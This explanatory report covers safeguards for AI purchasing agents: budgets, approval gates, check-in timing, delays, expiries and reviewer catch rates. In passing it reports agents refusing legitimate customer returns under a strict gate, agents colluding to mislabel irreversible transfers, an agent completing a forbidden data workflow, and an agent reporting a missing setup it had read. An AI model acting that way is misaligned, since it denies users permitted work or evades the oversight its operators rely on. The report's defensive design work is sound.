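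Undoing an agent's action can also erase other people's work. In the same study, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's mistake but also erased anything a colleague had written since. Deleting a database table that the agent had created by mistake erased a row that somebody had added later. In both cases the system looked as it had before the agent acted, so a simple check would have reported success.

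One reply is to assume the worst unless there is evidence for a safer class. If several classes fit a call, Waghmare and Sufi's software uses the most severe, and it treats a call it doesn't recognise as irreversible. A company can lower the class of a file edit by saving a copy first, but if saving fails, the original class applies. A backup can't lower the class of an action that reveals information to outsiders.

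This caution can also block legitimate requests. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that blocks any change that can't be undone well enough. It counts a cancellation fee as a partial loss and scores a sequence by its least reversible step, which avoids the problem with averages. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the shop, the gate mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations that customers may legitimately request. On the airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change did about as well as the full system, so the benefit may have come mostly from refusing more often.

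But Kang and colleagues tested a gate that refuses actions outright. Asking a person instead would let the legitimate returns through, but would cause an interruption. That seems worthwhile for the example company, since its agent uses a small set of tools and somebody could label them all in advance. If Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible is roughly right, few of the remaining requests should be necessary.

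The reply doesn't help when the software recognises an action but gives it the wrong class. Sufi reviewed 148 entries from the list, agreed with 75 and thought 67 belonged in a more severe class. He mostly approved ratings suggested by an AI, so this isn't strong evidence that the list is wrong. Still, a company that adopts somebody else's list should check how it classifies the tools its agent uses.

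### Harmless steps that complete a harmful sequence

A series of actions can cause harm even when each one is classified correctly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the detailed records into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only the last step has little reason to refuse.

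A simple defence is to treat any message to an outsider as irreversible once the agent has read data. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recordings of earlier agent runs. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular step, compared with 18 for a gate that paused for changes but never for reads. It added only nine requests to the 1,895 in harmless runs. All of the improvement came from treating visits to web pages as a possible leak. However, the rule exempts approved recipients, so it could miss the file sent to the auditor.

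Hossain and colleagues instead record where the contents of each file came from. Each new file links to everything the agent used to make it. Their approval screen shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and one sentence about the combined effect, for example that the attachment contains material from the detailed records. The reviewer can open the events that sentence is based on.

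In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A full log in time order reduced this to 32.5%, and the new screen reduced it to 24.2%. The log and the new screen contained the same facts, and the difference between their results could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing people the history. Decisions took a median of 33 seconds with the new screen, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

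The software behind the screen can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with one agent, this reduced the number of runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. But the software needs a complete record of what the agent did to work well. It caught 86.2% of violations that depended on earlier steps when it had full records, and 63.8% when some were missing.

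## Budgets over many actions and many agents

A limit on each order doesn't limit total spending. The example company's gate lets through any order of $500 or less, so at 200 orders a day the agent could spend $100,000 a day without sending the manager a request.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. A company lets an agent buy office supplies under two rules: any purchase above $100 needs approval, and total spending must stay within $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the $100 check, but together they come to $270. Software that checks each purchase separately can't enforce the daily rule, because it keeps no running total.

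This is a compositional policy violation, in which every step passes its own check but the sequence breaks the policy. A more accurate check on each purchase wouldn't help, because all three checks were correct.

Keeping a total doesn't help either if the software checks it too early. In an insurance example from the same paper, a manager must review any customer with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years before the insurer offers a quote. The first document lists $210,000 of losses, so the software chooses the automatic route. A later document adds a valid claim of $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000. Nobody repeats the check, so the customer gets an automatic quote.

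Kurady and colleagues agree that running the check last works for a single number, but an insurer may have limits on losses, premiums and exposure, which become final at different steps. They recommend recalculating each total from the original records just before the company commits itself. The purchasing agent reaches that point when the harness is about to place the order. If shipping raises a $480 order to $510, the gate should use $510.

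Earlier steps can also change what the check receives. Suppose an insurer escalates any application with three or more exceptions, and the software finds four. Before the final check, other steps remove one because of a corrected address, one as a duplicate and one as too small to matter. Each removal is defensible, but the final check counts one exception and doesn't escalate. Similarly, if each step summarises the file for the next, even a careful reviewer may receive only one of five facts that mattered.

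Most of the paper's authors work for a vendor, runctrl.ai. The paper proposes software to detect these violations but reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how common they are. The $90 example is arithmetic, though, and doesn't need an experiment.

The problem gets worse with several agents. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*, point out that each agent can obey its own limits while the group spends more than its owner intended. Somebody may also split a large order to stay below a limit, which is another reason to check the total. The total also has to cover the right accounts. If a company's records list the same department under two names, the software may keep two totals that are both too low.

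### How a cumulative budget works

To enforce the example company's $15,000 daily cap, software needs a total that stays correct while several orders are in progress. *The Irreversibility Budget* does this with reservations, a method it takes from databases. So does Wang (2026), in *AESP*, a protocol for agents that pay in digital currency. The steps are roughly these:

1. The software works out how much to charge the budget for the proposed order. This can be the price or the residual loss, the amount that would remain lost after any recovery.
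2. It adds that charge to everything the agent has spent or reserved in the current period.
3. If the sum is above the budget, it refuses the order or asks a person. Otherwise it reserves the money.
4. It places the order.
5. If the order succeeds, the reservation becomes spending. If the order fails, the software releases the money.

Steps 2 and 3 have to happen as one indivisible step. Suppose the company has $600 left for the day when two agents propose orders at the same moment, one for $400 of toner and one for $350 of paper. If the software checks both against the $600 before reserving anything, both pass and the day's total reaches $15,150. If it finishes checking and reserving for the toner first, the paper no longer fits:

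| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the orders | $14,400 | $0 | $600 |
| Software reserves $400 for toner | $14,400 | $400 | $200 |
| Software refuses $350 of paper | $14,400 | $400 | $200 |
| Supplier charges $380 for the toner | $14,780 | $0 | $220 |

Reserved money is hard to manage when nobody knows whether an order went through. If the supplier's website stops responding, the software might release the $400 after a minute and let another agent spend it. The supplier may then confirm the toner order, and the company will have spent the same money twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps the money reserved while the outcome is uncertain. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, charges the maximum if it can't get a better figure. Wang counts the money as spent once a signed payment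 has left the signing software, because the agent could still send it. These rules prevent double spending, but they can tie up money for orders that never went through.

Budget overruns do happen in practice. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents built on language models exceeded their budgets.

### Budgets for agents that delegate

An agent may hand part of its task to other agents, called sub-agents. If each sub-agent gets a fresh $15,000 budget, the agents can together exceed the company's cap. The usual solution is to deduct a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. If the purchasing agent gives $4,000 to a sub-agent that buys cleaning supplies, it has $11,000 left for everything else. Wang's protocol works this way, so a group of agents can't spend more than the top agent's limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to more than money. Its budgets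 include a ceiling on irreversible effects, and ceilings can only fall as work passes from one agent to the next.

The code that divides a budget needs testing too. Sikaroudi (2026) reports that an early version of *Concordat*, a programming library that enforces rules on agents, accepted negative amounts. An agent that handed over minus $1,000 would have increased its own allowance by $1,000. The next version fixed this.

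Dividing a budget also wastes some of it. *Token Budgets* tested three concurrent agents, each making a model call with an estimated cost of 31 units. An even split of 60 units gives each agent 20, too little for any of them to start. If the agents share the 60 units and reserve from them, there is room for one call at a time. When each agent had 33 units, all three finished, but together they spent only 69 of the 99 units. Separate allowances still make sense when one faulty agent might otherwise use up the whole budget.

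### Alerts and hard caps

Some products called budgets only send an alert, which doesn't help much if nobody is awake to respond. OpenAI's developer guide, *Spend limits*, distinguishes spend alerts, which send a notification while usage continues, from hard spend limits, which make further requests fail once spending reaches the limit. OpenAI introduced these hard limits on July 22, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Before that, customers complained in a forum thread, *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, that an earlier monthly cut-off had become an alert without notice.

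These limits apply to the bill for running the model, not to what the agent buys. An agent can order $10,000 of chairs with a few cents' worth of model use. But model providers' documentation shows what to check in any budget product:

| Hard cap | At the limit | What can still exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limit for developers | Requests fail | A little usage before the limit takes effect |
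| Google Cloud's spend cap | New use of one service in one project pauses | Requests in progress, late cost reports and fixed charges such as storage |
| Anthropic's gateway for companies | That developer's later requests fail | Requests in progress, or any request if the spending database is down |

Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that, by default, lets requests through when it can't reach its record of spending. A company can choose to block them instead. Letting requests through keeps developers working during an outage, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that sends irreversible payments.

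The scope of a cap can also be misleading. In Anthropic's gateway, a cap on a group applies to each member separately, so a $100 daily cap on ten contractors allows $1,000 a day in total. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that a limit on an organisation's default workspace may not stop usage by Anthropic's Managed Agents service, although the organisation's overall limit does. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that if somebody lifts a cap after it takes effect, it won't apply again that month unless they raise the amount.

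The cost of some model tasks isn't clear until they finish, according to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, so small overshoots are hard to avoid. Google recommends setting the cap slightly below the real limit. A purchasing agent usually has the price before it orders, so its software can reserve the full amount and enforce the cap strictly.

### A simulation of fifty purchasing agents

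*The Irreversibility Budget* compares per-order limits with a shared budget in a simulated company. Fifty agents each buy for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order. The company will tolerate up to $250,000 in losses over a trading day. A typical order is about $15,000, and on average the company could recover three quarters of an order's value.

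On a calm day, the agents order independently and stay well within the tolerance. Then a supplier's price alert makes an immediate purchase look sensible to all of them. For a twentieth of the day, each agent becomes a hundred times as likely to propose an order. This gives about 24 proposals in the calm periods and 125 during the burst.

With only the limits per order, the software approved every purchase, and losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs. On average they reached 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. The result got worse as the company added agents while its tolerance stayed the same:

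| Number of agents | Average loss with limits per order only |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times tolerance |
| 200 | 9.7 times tolerance |
| 1,000 | 48 times tolerance |

With a shared budget of $250,000, no run exceeded the tolerance, and losses averaged about 0.48 times the tolerance at every size. Losses stayed low because the software deducted 52% of each order's price from the budget, which was nearly the worst-case loss, while the average loss was 25%. A $15,000 order used $7,800 of the budget but lost $3,750 on average. The budget therefore allowed about 32 such orders, with total losses of around $120,000.

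The simulation also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once losses reach the tolerance. The final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance when the software received loss data instantly, but 2.2 times when the data was delayed by the length of the burst. The delayed breaker was barely better than none because the agents had already placed the orders by the time the data arrived. A company that relies on a spending report the next morning has the same problem.

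The shared budget's drawbacks appeared mostly during the burst. It allowed all the routine orders before the alert, but only 14% of those in the burst. Once the budget ran out, routine orders also stopped until the next period. A larger budget allowed more of the orders in the burst, but when it was set at twice the tolerance, up to a third of runs ended with excessive losses.

Some of this lost work is avoidable. In a test where one group of agents behaved badly, another group could complete only 48% of its work from the shared budget. Giving the faulty group its own smaller limit raised that to 89%. In another test, an approver could authorise up to 50 extra orders in each period. This let 93% of the orders after the burst go ahead and added $75,000 of exposure, which the software recorded separately as approved.

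In the simulation, agents react to the same event in the same way. To test this assumption, the researchers examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. The outside action an agent took depended mainly on the task, not the agent. When different agents met the same planted instruction, 84% on average took the same action. This supports the assumption, but the runs involved customer service tasks and simulated attacks, not companies buying supplies.

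### When the prices are wrong

The shared budget did so well partly because the simulation supplied the correct charges. When the software charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and nothing in the software's records showed a problem. When it charged four times the correct amount, the agents could complete only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. A company that is unsure of its estimates should set them too high, because somebody will soon notice if orders stop.

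Charging the budget the full price of every order requires no estimates, but it uses up much of the budget on orders that the company could cancel. With a mixture of refundable and final purchases, charging for residual loss allowed 1.8 times as much spending as charging the full price. However, when agents working together falsely labelled final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs, so the labels have to come from a source other than the agent.

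Correct estimates can also become wrong all at once. If fifty agents buy the same product because of the same alert, they may all try to return it later, when nobody wants it. The researchers simulated this by cutting the average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, even though the records still showed the company within budget. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the software detected the burst almost immediately. When detection was delayed by one tenth of the burst, 39% of runs still failed, and when it was delayed by one fifth, the detector made no difference.

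This seems like the method's most serious weakness, because a shared alert is exactly the situation in which a company needs a shared budget. A simple precaution would be to use the worst-case loss for any product that many agents buy.

### A daily budget also depends on the clock

A budget per day already combines value and time. Whether the software allows a $400 order depends on the price and on what the agents have bought in the past day. (European payment rules also use cumulative limits for some small payments.)

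The period can follow the calendar or roll forward. If the example company's cap resets at midnight, a faulty agent could spend $15,000 on Monday afternoon and another $15,000 on Tuesday morning. A rolling 24-hour budget prevents this because each purchase counts against the cap for 24 hours. Wang uses rolling periods for the daily and weekly budgets and a calendar month for the longest one.

Even with a rolling budget, a mistake can use up the money quickly. Wang notes that an agent can spend everything left in its daily budget within seconds. The example company's agent is slower, but if an error raised every order to $480 from nine o'clock, the agent would use up the $15,000 after 31 orders, at about a quarter past ten, well before the check-in at eleven. Normal spending is around $1,500 an hour, so the company could add an hourly budget of $2,500. The software would then refuse the sixth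 order, about a quarter of an hour after the mistake began.

A short period is less useful against slow losses because the budget keeps refilling. When the simulation spread harmful orders over three periods, a budget that reset each period let through 72% of them. The company would need hourly, daily and perhaps monthly limits to cover both cases. Even then, an agent that bought the wrong $60 item all day at its normal pace would spend $12,000 without exceeding the hourly or daily limit.

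## How time-based hand-offs work

To catch a steady stream of wrong $60 orders, the example company needs somebody to read them, and time-based hand-offs bring that person in. These hand-offs come in three forms, which differ in when the clock starts and in what happens if the person does nothing:

| Form | What starts the clock | What the person sees | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
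| Check-in | The start of the task or the last check-in | The work so far | The agent waits or carries on, depending on its settings |
| Execution delay | The decision to act | One pending action | The action goes ahead |
| Expiry | The grant of permission | A request to renew it | The agent can no longer act |

### Check-ins by the clock or by the step

At the example company's eleven o'clock check-in, the harness stops placing orders while the manager reads the list. The manager can let the agent continue, correct its instructions, cancel orders that haven't shipped, or end the task. If the agent continues, the timer restarts.

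The company could schedule check-ins by number of orders instead of by time. At 25 orders an hour, a check-in every fifty orders is the same as one every two hours, as long as the agent is working normally. If a fault makes the agent order ten times as fast, it reaches fifty orders after 12 minutes, but with only a two-hour check-in it would keep ordering until it hit the daily cap. If the agent gets stuck on a supplier's website, it may never reach fifty orders, and only the time-based check-in would get a person to look at it. It makes sense to use both and check at whichever comes first.

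Elapsed time is a poor measure of work for agents that spend a lot of time waiting. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a jellyfishresearch study of companies that use the coding agent Claude Code, describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Hourly check-ins would have interrupted someone three times when there was almost no work to review.

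### How to calculate the best interval

Frequent check-ins take up people's time, and infrequent ones let mistakes run for longer. A simple formula can balance the two costs. Suppose each check costs *k* dollars and happens every *T* hours, so checking costs *k/T* an hour. Lasting errors begin at a rate of *λ* per hour, and each costs *a* dollars an hour until somebody notices it. An error is equally likely to begin at any moment between two check-ins, so on average it lasts for half the interval, *T/2*, and costs *aT/2*. The total cost per hour is therefore:

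*C(T) = k/T + λaT/2*

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, *−k/T² + λa/2*, is zero, which gives:

*T = √(2k/(λa))*

Suppose a check costs the example company $30, or half an hour of a manager's time. A lasting error, such as a wrong product code that the agent reuses in every order, begins once every 20 working hours, so *λ* is 0.05. The agent spends about $1,500 an hour, and in the worst case the error makes all of that spending worthless, so *a* is $1,500. The best interval between checks is then √(60/75), or 0.89 hours (about 54 minutes).

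| Interval | Cost of checking, per hour | Cost of unnoticed errors, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $120 | $9 | $129 |
| 30 minutes | $60 | $19 | $79 |
| 54 minutes | $33 | $34 | $67 |
| 2 hours | $15 | $75 | $90 |
| 4 hours | $8 | $150 | $158 |

On these figures, the company's two-hour check-in costs about $180 a day more than the best interval. But if the company could recover three quarters of the wasted money by returning goods, *a* would fall to $375 and the best interval would be 107 minutes, which is close to two hours. The company doesn't need precise estimates because, with the square root, an error rate four times as high only halves the best interval.

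The formula makes several assumptions that a company should check against its own case:

- Errors begin at a constant rate and independently of each other. If they come in clusters, a fixed interval is too long just after an error and too short the rest of the time.
- Each check costs the same. In practice, a manager who waits longer has more orders to read. Reading every order costs the same per hour at any interval, so *k* should include only the fixed cost of each check, such as stopping other work and opening the records. If that is a quarter of the $30, the best interval falls to 27 minutes.
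- The manager always notices the error. If the manager has only an even chance of noticing it at each check-in, it lasts for one and a half intervals on average, and the best interval falls to 31 minutes. This assumes that a second look is a fresh chance. A manager who doesn't know the right product code will miss the error every time.
- The agent loses nothing by waiting. If each pause also delays $30 worth of work, the cost of a check doubles and the best interval rises to 76 minutes.

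The most important assumption is that an error costs money gradually. Suppose each error also causes an immediate, unrecoverable loss *L*, such as a $2,000 transfer to the wrong account. This adds *λL*, or $100 an hour, to the total. The term doesn't contain *T*, so checking every minute wouldn't reduce it. This $100 is also more than the $67 that the best interval costs, so a company whose agent makes such transfers should first try to prevent them.

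### An experiment on when to check

Engineers have long used models like this to schedule inspections of railway tracks and factories. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, adapted the idea to agents that carry out a task in a fixed sequence of steps. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. When the result was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything after that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

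The researchers' model estimates how long each part of this process takes and how likely the agent is to get each step right. It assumes that one wrong step spoils all the later ones. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. For a 16-step task, the model places a check after almost every step if the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it places one only at the end. If a few steps in the middle are unusually error-prone, it places more of the checks there.

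To test the model, the researchers asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted the errors at the same point in both versions.

The checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Almost all the benefit came from errors near the start:

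| Where the error was | Change in completion time with checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

This makes sense, because an agent that goes wrong at the last step has little to redo, but the person has already spent time on the earlier checks. Each check was also 38% quicker on average because people had fewer steps to review.

The simulated agent got each step right only 87.5% to 93% of the time, depending on the task, so it would finish about a third of tasks without a mistake. Newer agents do much better on short tasks like these, and under the researchers' model they would need fewer checks and save less time from them. The experiment didn't compare the model's checkpoints with a simple rule such as checking every four steps. In a separate simulation, the model's checkpoints did only slightly better than the best number of checkpoints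 placed at random. So a company probably gains more from choosing roughly the right number of checkpoints than from working out exactly where to put them.

Only time could be lost in the experiment, and the agent could redo any step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent seems.

### Checking sooner after an error

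The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for agents because an agent keeps its earlier output in its context and may build on a mistake. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to open a file in the wrong place after finding the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had read the code that contained it.

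To find out whether this is a pattern, the researchers compared two kinds of statistical model on records of real agent runs. One predicted errors from context, such as the project and how long the session had lasted. The other, called a Hawkes model, also used the history of earlier errors and assumed that each error's influence fades with time. Researchers also use Hawkes models for other events that come in clusters, such as cyberattacks.

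The history improved predictions in both datasets. The first contained coding sessions from five projects, and the researchers tested their predictions on 78 sessions with 52 errors. Using the history to predict when errors would happen made the observed record about 1.2 times as likely per error. The second dataset contained 950 runs of agents on multi-step tasks with conflicting goals, and there the history improved predictions of which decisions would fail. The gains are modest, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The labels in the coding data are provisional, and some errors may have happened earlier than recorded.

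The results also don't prove that one error causes the next. Some tasks may be harder than others, which would make errors cluster even if none of them affected the rest. A recent error is a reason to check in either case, but the cause affects what the person should do. If the agent is building on its own mistake, correcting the record may stop the run of errors, but if the task is too hard, the person may have to take it over.

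The researchers then tested policies for handing control back and forth, but only in a simulation whose rules they chose. In it, errors make further errors more likely, and human checking weakens that effect. A policy that learned from the history of errors scored better than keeping either the agent or a human in control throughout. In runs that began with the agent in charge, this policy gave humans control for 46.4% of the time in the standard setting. That share fell to 0.9% when errors triggered each other half as strongly, and rose to 73.6% when the effect was 1.5 times as strong. A company can't use these percentages as targets because they depend on the assumed costs, but it can infer from them that the right amount of supervision may change a lot with how strongly errors cluster.

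The simulation also assumes that the supervisor learns of each error immediately, but the example company's manager may not learn of a wrong order until the next check-in. A practical version of the policy would shorten the interval whenever a check-in finds a lasting error. If the error rate is temporarily four times as high, the formula gives an interval of 27 minutes instead of 54. The company could return to the normal interval after a few clean check-ins.

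An agent doesn't have to wait for a scheduled check-in to report errors that software can detect. Claude Code has a mode in which another model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the product goes back to asking the user for approval if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. This hand-off depends on the number of blocked actions rather than on elapsed time. A purchasing agent could have a similar rule, such as checking in immediately after three rejected orders in a row.

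### How long agents run without a person

Most coding agents stop long before a 54-minute check-in would be due. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, measured from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

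Newer figures point to longer runs, at least among some users. In jellyfishresearch's data up to late April 2026, the median turn lasted one minute, but one in a hundred lasted at least 27 minutes and one in a thousand at least 94. The two studies cover different users and measure time differently, so the difference between their results isn't a reliable measure of growth. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counted actions rather than time in about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

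So a check-in every 54 minutes would affect fewer than one turn in a hundred in either dataset. It may still be worth having, because the most unreviewed work builds up in those turns. But ordinary coding sessions rely mostly on the agent stopping by itself and on the user watching. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users interrupted it most often to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

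Anthropic reported that by August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

None of this applies directly to a purchasing agent, which may work through orders all day with no natural reason to stop, so a scheduled check-in matters more. Only a tiny share of the actions in Anthropic's broader sample looked irreversible, but the share could be far higher for an agent that mostly makes payments.

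Check-ins that pause the agent can also take a lot of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

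A company with unusually heavy AI use may not be typical, but anyone who supervises several agents will be familiar with the delay while an agent waits for review. One solution is to let the agent keep working while the manager reads. At 25 orders an hour, 12 or 13 more orders would go through during a half-hour review, most of them around $60. Accepting those orders to avoid the delay is reasonable unless the last check-in found a problem.

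### Execution delays

Seven large banks in Singapore use an execution delay to protect customers from scams. The safeguard covers personal accounts with at least S$50,000, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining*, updated in October 2025.

The waiting period starts when a payment, together with the withdrawals of the past 24 hours, would take out more than half of the account's balance. The bank then holds that payment and all later ones for 24 hours, or rejects them, as the Association of Banks in Singapore explains. For example, if a customer with S$100,000 transfers S$30,000 in the morning, a second transfer of S$25,000 that afternoon would bring the total to S$55,000, so the bank would hold or reject the second transfer.

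The bank notifies the customer immediately. According to Fintech News Singapore, a customer who recognises a scam can cancel the payment during the 24 hours. If the customer does nothing, the bank then releases it automatically. Customers can't approve certain recipients in advance to avoid the hold, since a scammer could persuade them to do it. But standing orders, some other recurring payments and payments to recognised billing organisations are exempt.

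The bank sends its notice through the app or website that the customer used for the payment. If an agent made the payment there, the agent might be the only one to see the notice. A company that delays an agent's payments should send the notice to a person through a channel that the agent can't read or operate.

Blockchain organisations use a similar device called a time lock. After members vote for a change to the organisation's software or finances, a program holds the change for a set period before it takes effect. During that time, members can check what the change would do, cancel it if the rules allow, or withdraw their money.

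Execution delays can also fix the main weakness of check-ins, which is that they come too late to stop irreversible actions. If the example company's manager checks every two hours and needs up to half an hour to read the list, the harness could hold every order for two and a half hours. An order that the agent proposes just after nine would then go to the supplier at half past eleven, after the manager has read it. The manager could stop a $2,000 mistake before it costs anything, so check-ins could then reduce the *λL* term in the formula.

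The drawback is that every order is delayed. That hardly matters for printer paper, but it would matter for a spare part that a broken machine needs or for a product that might sell out. The company could delay only the orders that it can't cancel afterwards, because the supplier's cancellation period already gives it time to stop the others.

### Expiries

The expiry clock starts when someone grants the agent permission to act, and the agent's behaviour doesn't affect it. Payment mandates and AWS's spending sessions both work this way.

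Expiry times are most useful for permissions that people have forgotten. In the example of the unwanted shirt, if the shop permission had lapsed after a day, the agent would have had to ask again, and the user could have said no.

An expiry stops the agent if a manager ignores the renewal request, whereas an execution delay lets a payment go through if the manager ignores it. This makes an expiry safer when people are busy or have left the company, but more disruptive when the agent's work is legitimate.

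The length of the permission limits how much an abandoned agent can spend. Suppose the example company closes a department on Tuesday evening and forgets about its purchasing agent. If the permission lapses on Friday evening, the agent can work for three more days and spend about $36,000 at its normal pace, or $45,000 if it reaches the cap every day. A daily expiry would prevent that spending, but somebody would have to renew the permission every morning, and might soon do so without thinking. Each renewal request should therefore list what the agent has bought since the last one, so that the manager reviews the agent's work before letting it continue.

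An expiry can also interrupt a task at a bad moment. If the agent cancels one supplier's order and loses its permission before it places the replacement, the company has no toner on order. Before the agent starts a series of linked steps, the harness can check that enough time remains to finish them. An expiry doesn't undo earlier actions, so orders already placed with the supplier will still arrive.

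### What happens when nobody answers

Check-ins and value gates both depend on a person who may be at lunch. The timeout rule determines what the system does if no answer comes in time. Suppose the gate holds two orders at ten past twelve, and the manager doesn't reply:

| Timeout rule | 60 cartons of gloves, ordered by mistake | Office chairs that a department needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The company buys them | The company buys them |
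| Cancel | The company avoids the mistake | Somebody has to ask again |
| Pass it on | A second manager decides | A second manager decides |

Products differ in their default timeout rule. *Set Human Oversight*, from HiveMQ, whose software connects industrial equipment and now also runs agents, describes three options: continue, skip the action for now, or reject it. If a company doesn't choose one, the agent continues after five minutes "as if a person approved it". With that setting, the example company's gate would only delay the action by five minutes if nobody responded, and the gloves would be on their way by a quarter past twelve.

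Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample program for developers, takes the opposite approach. Temporal makes software that keeps long-running programs going through crashes. In the sample, a language model proposes an action, and if the action is risky, such as deleting data from a live database, the program waits for approval. If nobody answers within five minutes, the program cancels the action.

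When nobody answers a request to approve a purchase, cancelling is usually cheaper than proceeding. Suppose 5% of the orders that the gate holds are mistakes that would cost $800 each, and requesting a legitimate order again takes $10 of staff time. Proceeding then costs an average of $40 per request, while cancelling costs $9.50. HiveMQ also recommends rejecting high-impact actions, which it calls "controlled", when approval times out. Its documentation is inconsistent about what happens if a company sets no timeout rule for that category. One passage says that the action won't run without approval, while another lists continuing as the fallback for all categories, so it is safer to set the rule to reject explicitly.

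However, cancelling is safe only if doing nothing is safe. In one of HiveMQ's sample configurations, an agent finds that products have failed quality checks and asks to stop the production line. If nobody responds within ten minutes, the software rejects the request, so the line keeps running. A factory might reasonably prefer the agent to stop the line in that case, because a person can restart it later.

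Passing the request to someone else postpones this choice, provided that someone else is available. Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* describes a system that sends reminders, escalates unanswered requests, and records each step. The company still needs a rule for what happens when the last person on the list doesn't answer.

It may be better to avoid unanswered requests in the first place. For agents that work at night, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call or running the agent only when staff are present. It also suggests letting the agent continue after a short timeout, but only for actions that are acceptable without approval. The example company could stop its purchasing agent at the end of the working day and send lunchtime requests to a second manager.

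HiveMQ advises against setting the timeout for an answer longer than the gap between an agent's runs, because requests from several runs can pile up. Temporal's software can wait for days without using any computing power, which suits decisions that need careful thought. But prices and stock can change in that time. If the manager approves the $740 chairs three days late, the harness should check the price again before it places the order.

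## How well people review what the gate sends them

Value gates and check-ins both rely on a person to review a request or a list and make a decision. Their usefulness depends on the *catch rate*, the share of wrong actions sent for review that the reviewer stops. If the example company's manager approves everything, the $500 gate only delays the purchase of the 60 cartons of gloves by a few minutes.

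Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a manager reviews orders. Suppose the gate sends the manager 100 orders, of which five are mistakes. A perfect manager rejects those five and approves the other 95, for a catch rate of 100%. A manager who rejects five good orders and approves all five mistakes also approves 95, but has a catch rate of zero.

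Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. So they don't approve everything by reflex, though someone may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

The easiest way to measure a catch rate is to plant requests that researchers know are wrong. In a test Anthropic reported in August 2026, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

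The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. Anthropic also had an interest in a low catch rate, because it published the result in an announcement that automatic review would replace these prompts by default. But a catch rate several times as high would still be poor.

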